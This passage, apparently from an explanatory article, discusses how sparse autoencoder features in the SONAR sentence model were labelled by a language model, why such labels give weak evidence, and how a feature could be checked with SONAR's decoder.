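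To label a feature, Pochinkov and Darmawan gave a language model the ten sentences that activated it most and asked for a description. The same model then used the description to pick out four strongly activating sentences mixed with eight random ones. It described one feature as responding to sentences with a word for a cat, and scored perfectly with this description. Because one model both wrote and tested the descriptions, Pochinkov and Darmawan treat high scores as evidence of self-consistency, not as outside confirmation. The test is also easy, since few random sentences mention any animal and the broader description "sentences about animals" might have scored just as well.

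The published descriptions of these sparse autoencoders mention no feature for grammaticality or any other kind of correctness. This is weak evidence against such a feature, because the training data came mainly from translation corpora. If jumbled sentences are rare in those corpora, a sparse autoencoder would gain little from a feature for them.

Readable labels may not reveal much about what SONAR learned, either. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found similarly interpretable features in trained language models and in models with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data, even though they explained 71% of the variance. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random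 features did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour.

The cat feature could be tested with SONAR's decoder. If increasing the feature in the vector for `dog is happy` made the decoder output `cat is happy`, the decoder would be using it. A candidate feature for grammaticality would have to pass the same test.
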